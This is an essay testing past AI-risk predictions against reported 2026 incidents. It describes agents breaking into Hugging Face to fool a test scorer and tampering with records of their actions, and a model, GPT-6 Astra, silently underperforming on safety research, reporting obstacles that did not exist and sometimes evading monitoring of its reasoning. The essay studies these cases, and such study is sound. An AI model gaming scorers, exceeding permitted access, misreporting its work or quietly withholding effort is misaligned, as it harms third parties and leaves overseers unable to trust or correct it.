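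Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements. In 531 assessments, nine volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true 42% of the time, which is impressive for such specific predictions. However, a review that Kurzweil commissioned gave him 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, in which computing keeps improving exponentially, deserves more trust than his judgement.

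They even found a testable prediction in John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined himself following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, without understanding a word, and argued that a computer running a program wouldn't understand either. This puts no limit on what computers can do. But if only brain-like components produce understanding, and understanding makes it easier to behave intelligently, a team using such components should succeed before a team programming ordinary computers. In 2014 it was too early to judge. The prediction now looks wrong, because the systems that can discuss almost any subject run on ordinary digital chips. (They use artificial neural networks, but as software, which is the kind of system Searle had in mind.)

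The last case was Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues separated a weak claim, that an ordinary AI design could develop these drives, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true because each drive would help a system achieve its goal.

The strong claim is harder to defend, because many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. If AI could have any motivation that people have, Omohundro has to explain why it wouldn't resemble these people, or why they would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. He also has to assume that a system gains more than it loses by becoming a strict maximiser of expected utility. An agent that doesn't fully understand its own values might avoid this change, since it could permanently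 lose any value it failed to write down.

Armstrong and colleagues still thought Omohundro's model was useful, much as economists find supply and demand curves useful. A designer can start from the model and explain why a particular system would behave differently. They also thought the argument was stronger because critics kept proposing easy solutions that turned out to have flaws. Those failed solutions are good evidence that the danger is hard to rule out, but weaker evidence that it is likely.

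One real case is enough to establish the weak claim, but the strong claim is about how often something happens, so it needs evidence from many systems, including those that behave well.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tests when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

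The test designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended, so an agent given one of these could pass only by fooling the scoring program. To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators examined the reasoning of 100 that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
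| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had little time to check its work. But the figures changed how people understood the attack, and Platformer corrected its earlier account of the motive.

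The attack fits instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Agents that only had to pass a test sought information, access and computing resources that were outside their instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi had already described another OpenAI model's misbehaviour as an early form of instrumental convergence and written that everything was "going as predicted".

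The agents' attitude to self-preservation matches the predictions less well. Some gave up their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. One with plenty of its budget left was reluctant at first, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Bostrom had allowed that software with many copies may not need to protect any particular one. But he assumed the sacrifice would serve the copy's own goal, whereas these agents often helped others with different tasks. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

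If we choose a goal after seeing the behaviour, we can make any behaviour fit the theory. We would be doing that here if we said the agents' real goal was for agents like them to pass.

Training explains the attack about as well as planning from a goal does, and it explains the cooperation better. If developers reward a system for high scores, and a trick that fools the scorer sometimes works, training will reinforce the trick. One researcher noted that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Many agents also wanted to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned that scorers ignore it. An agent that worked everything out from its goal would probably have worried about both the record and the reasoning.

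These explanations are compatible. Training might produce a habit of collecting login details, or a general skill at finding means to an end, which leads an agent to collect login details when they are useful. To tell the two apart, researchers could put agents in situations unlike any in training. An agent with only the habit would collect login details even when they were useless and overlook an unfamiliar resource that would help, while one with the general skill would do the opposite.

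The incident provides some evidence of both habit and planning. Many agents joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, which looks like habit. A leading coordinator seems to have lost interest after other agents found no link between Hugging Face and its test, which looks more like planning. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly.

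### Worse work on safety research

A system that acts to preserve its goals has a reason to hinder research that would help people change them. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi notes that some researchers had been looking for such sabotage, although the idea seemed rather paranoid. In November 2026, OpenAI reported behavior that looked like such sabotage in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

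OpenAI's researchers noticed that the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI made no progress for days, then advanced quickly with a different model.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that OpenAI tested this by changing only the names, comments and documentation in a programming task, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research into making AI more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden grading checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did about equally well on both.

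The researchers then removed some of Astra's attempts to see what was behind the gap.

| Attempts included | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Leaving out open refusals | 5 |
| Also leaving out those where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also leaving out those where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap disappeared only after accounting for ethical doubts. This suggests that Astra did worse work when something about a task seemed wrong, even if it didn't refuse. But the doubts may not have caused the worse work, since the tasks that raised them might also have been harder.

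According to IT之家, OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. When the researchers told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. The gap had been close to zero early in reinforcement learning and widened as training continued. One of the graders in that training also tended to score silent withholding higher than open refusal or full help, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this was the cause. Its researchers searched Astra's reasoning and found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, but they couldn't exclude motives that didn't appear in the reasoning.

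An OpenAI employee known as roon argued that Astra was uncomfortable with tasks such as training other models to evade safeguards, and had no grand scheme. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought that safety research was close to what models learn to refuse, but not close enough for an outright refusal. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. He is right that the concealment is a fault whatever caused it, but we can't infer from it that Astra was protecting its goals.

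So the behaviour matches the prediction, while the evidence favours a different cause from the one that the prediction gives. It isn't enough to point out that the gap grew during training, because a goal that Astra wanted to protect would also have come from training. A better test would separate two features that often occur together in safety research:

| Task | Sounds dangerous? | Would make AI easier to correct? |
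|---|---|---|
| Attacking a company's website to test its defences | Yes | No |
| Preparing lessons that teach future models to accept shutdown | No | Yes |

A cautious model would do badly at the first task, and a model protecting its goals or those of its successors would do badly at the second. The one anecdote of the second sort comes from online posts, quoted by thezvi, in which Keltan, a MIRI employee, complained that Astra kept spoiling videos about AI risk but worked well on videos for a youth arts charity. Making a video isn't obviously dangerous, so discomfort with hacking doesn't explain this. But the MIRI videos may have been harder to make, and nobody has compared matched tasks of this kind.

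### Predicted behaviour that didn't appear

OpenAI reports that Astra is more capable than Sol but less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. If resource-seeking came from intelligence alone, we might expect each more capable model to do more of it. After the Hugging Face attack, the company designed a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, Astra never did, while Sol without safeguards did in 48% of cases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra also set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol.

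This counts against a simple link between capability and misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish the reverse. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix this problem after the attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra carried out simulated attacks outside its assigned task more often than Sol. But Astra carried out far fewer of these attacks when researchers stated explicitly that anything not on a list was out of bounds, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

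A single clear sentence could change the behaviour of an agent that misjudged what its users wanted, or one that expected to lose marks for breaking an explicit rule, but it wouldn't change the behaviour of one that sought access regardless of the consequences. Clear rules don't always work, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that their actions were outside their task, but hardly any of them stopped.

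In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that tampered with their records were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. There was no sign of a plan to deceive humanity, which many stories about superintelligence involve. The tampering was also a large mistake, since the scorer never ran the check the agents were trying to evade, and they could have passed by submitting answers they already had.

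### How should anyone predict something new?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about method on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Hanson said it was too easy to invent an abstraction, such as recursive self-improvement, and decide that it would govern the future. He wanted people to test each abstraction on past cases before applying it to unseen ones. He preferred economists' ideas about growth and innovation because those had already been tested this way.

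Yudkowsky replied that a past pattern is a poor guide once its causes change. Moore's law, for example, depends partly on how fast human engineers think. If AI engineers thought a thousand times faster, there would be no reason to expect the number of transistors on a chip to still take two years to double.

This is a good argument that the pattern would change, but we can't work out the new pattern from it. If thinking were the only thing that took time, each doubling would take about 17.5 hours. If building factories took most of the time, the change would be much smaller. To choose between these, we need to learn from past cases how long each part of the work takes.

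Past cases are also open to interpretation. Hanson used the jumps in economic growth that came with farming and industry to predict another jump. Armstrong and colleagues tested this model by imagining small changes to history, such as the ancient Greeks starting a slow industrial revolution, or Europe having little coal and industrialising later. These changes would have altered the dates, so the pattern seems to depend on accidents. Moore's law survived this test better, because it is hard to think of a small change to recent history that would have stopped it.

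In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson again argued against a sudden takeover by one small AI project. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage in which he lists fifteen arguments. Several come from the history of AI, in which a system's overall design had mattered only modestly and better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are much less conclusive than his confident wording suggests.

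So far Hanson has been right that no small team would pull far ahead of the world after a single insight. Progress has come from large companies spending enormous sums on hardware. The book's main premise, that simulated human brains would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, has so far been less accurate. By late 2026, language models were far ahead of any brain simulation.

Another reader of Muehlhauser's post, J. Storrs Hall, made a better prediction from a past case. Aviation attracted little money until people saw that aeroplanes worked, and then it grew very quickly. Hall expected the same of AI: early successes would attract money and talent, which would bring further successes. This is close to what happened. The comparison worked because investors respond to success similarly whatever the technology.

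In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt suggested combining several guides to how future AI will behave. The first is current AI systems, but extrapolating from them will miss some of the new abilities that can appear as systems grow. The second is humans, since future systems may learn to do things people do well, such as long-term planning. The third is a thought experiment about what a perfect optimiser would do. This can reveal problems the others miss, but it leaves out how neural networks learn, and Steinhardt thought people who relied on it tended to be too pessimistic.

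The 2026 cases support him. Someone who imagined a perfect optimiser could have predicted that agents would try to fool a scorer, but probably not that they would sacrifice themselves for strangers. Someone who compared the agents with people, who often join a group effort without asking what they will gain, would have had a better chance of predicting the sacrifice. Astra's silent reluctance is easier to understand by looking at how developers train current models to refuse dangerous requests.

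### Could any observation count against the warnings?

The philosopher John Danaher thought that no evidence could count against some warnings about AI, such as Bostrom's warning that an AI might behave well only until it was strong enough to turn on people. In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), he compared this to how "sceptical theists" respond to the problem of evil. They say that God may allow suffering for reasons people can't understand, so even suffering that looks pointless is no evidence against God.

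Critics of sceptical theism object that it makes too much else uncertain. If any horror might serve a hidden good, we can't be confident that we should prevent one. Similarly, if any well-behaved AI might be hiding its intentions, it is hard to see how we could ever trust one. Danaher thought this might be a reason to reject the warnings or another reason to take them seriously.

His comparison is fair if an unsafe system never misbehaves in tests. Otherwise, good behaviour is some evidence of safety, and we can calculate how much. Suppose we initially think a system is 50% likely to be unsafe, a safe system never misbehaves, and an unsafe one has an independent chance of misbehaving in each test.

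| Chance that an unsafe system reveals itself in a test | Probability that it is unsafe after 1 clean test | After 10 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 3% |
| 2% | 49% | 45% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to the top row, since they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. If later systems are as easy to catch, a long record of clean tests should reassure us. But OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when researchers told it to. So anyone who uses clean tests as evidence of safety also has to estimate how often an unsafe system would fail them, and this estimate could change with each new model.
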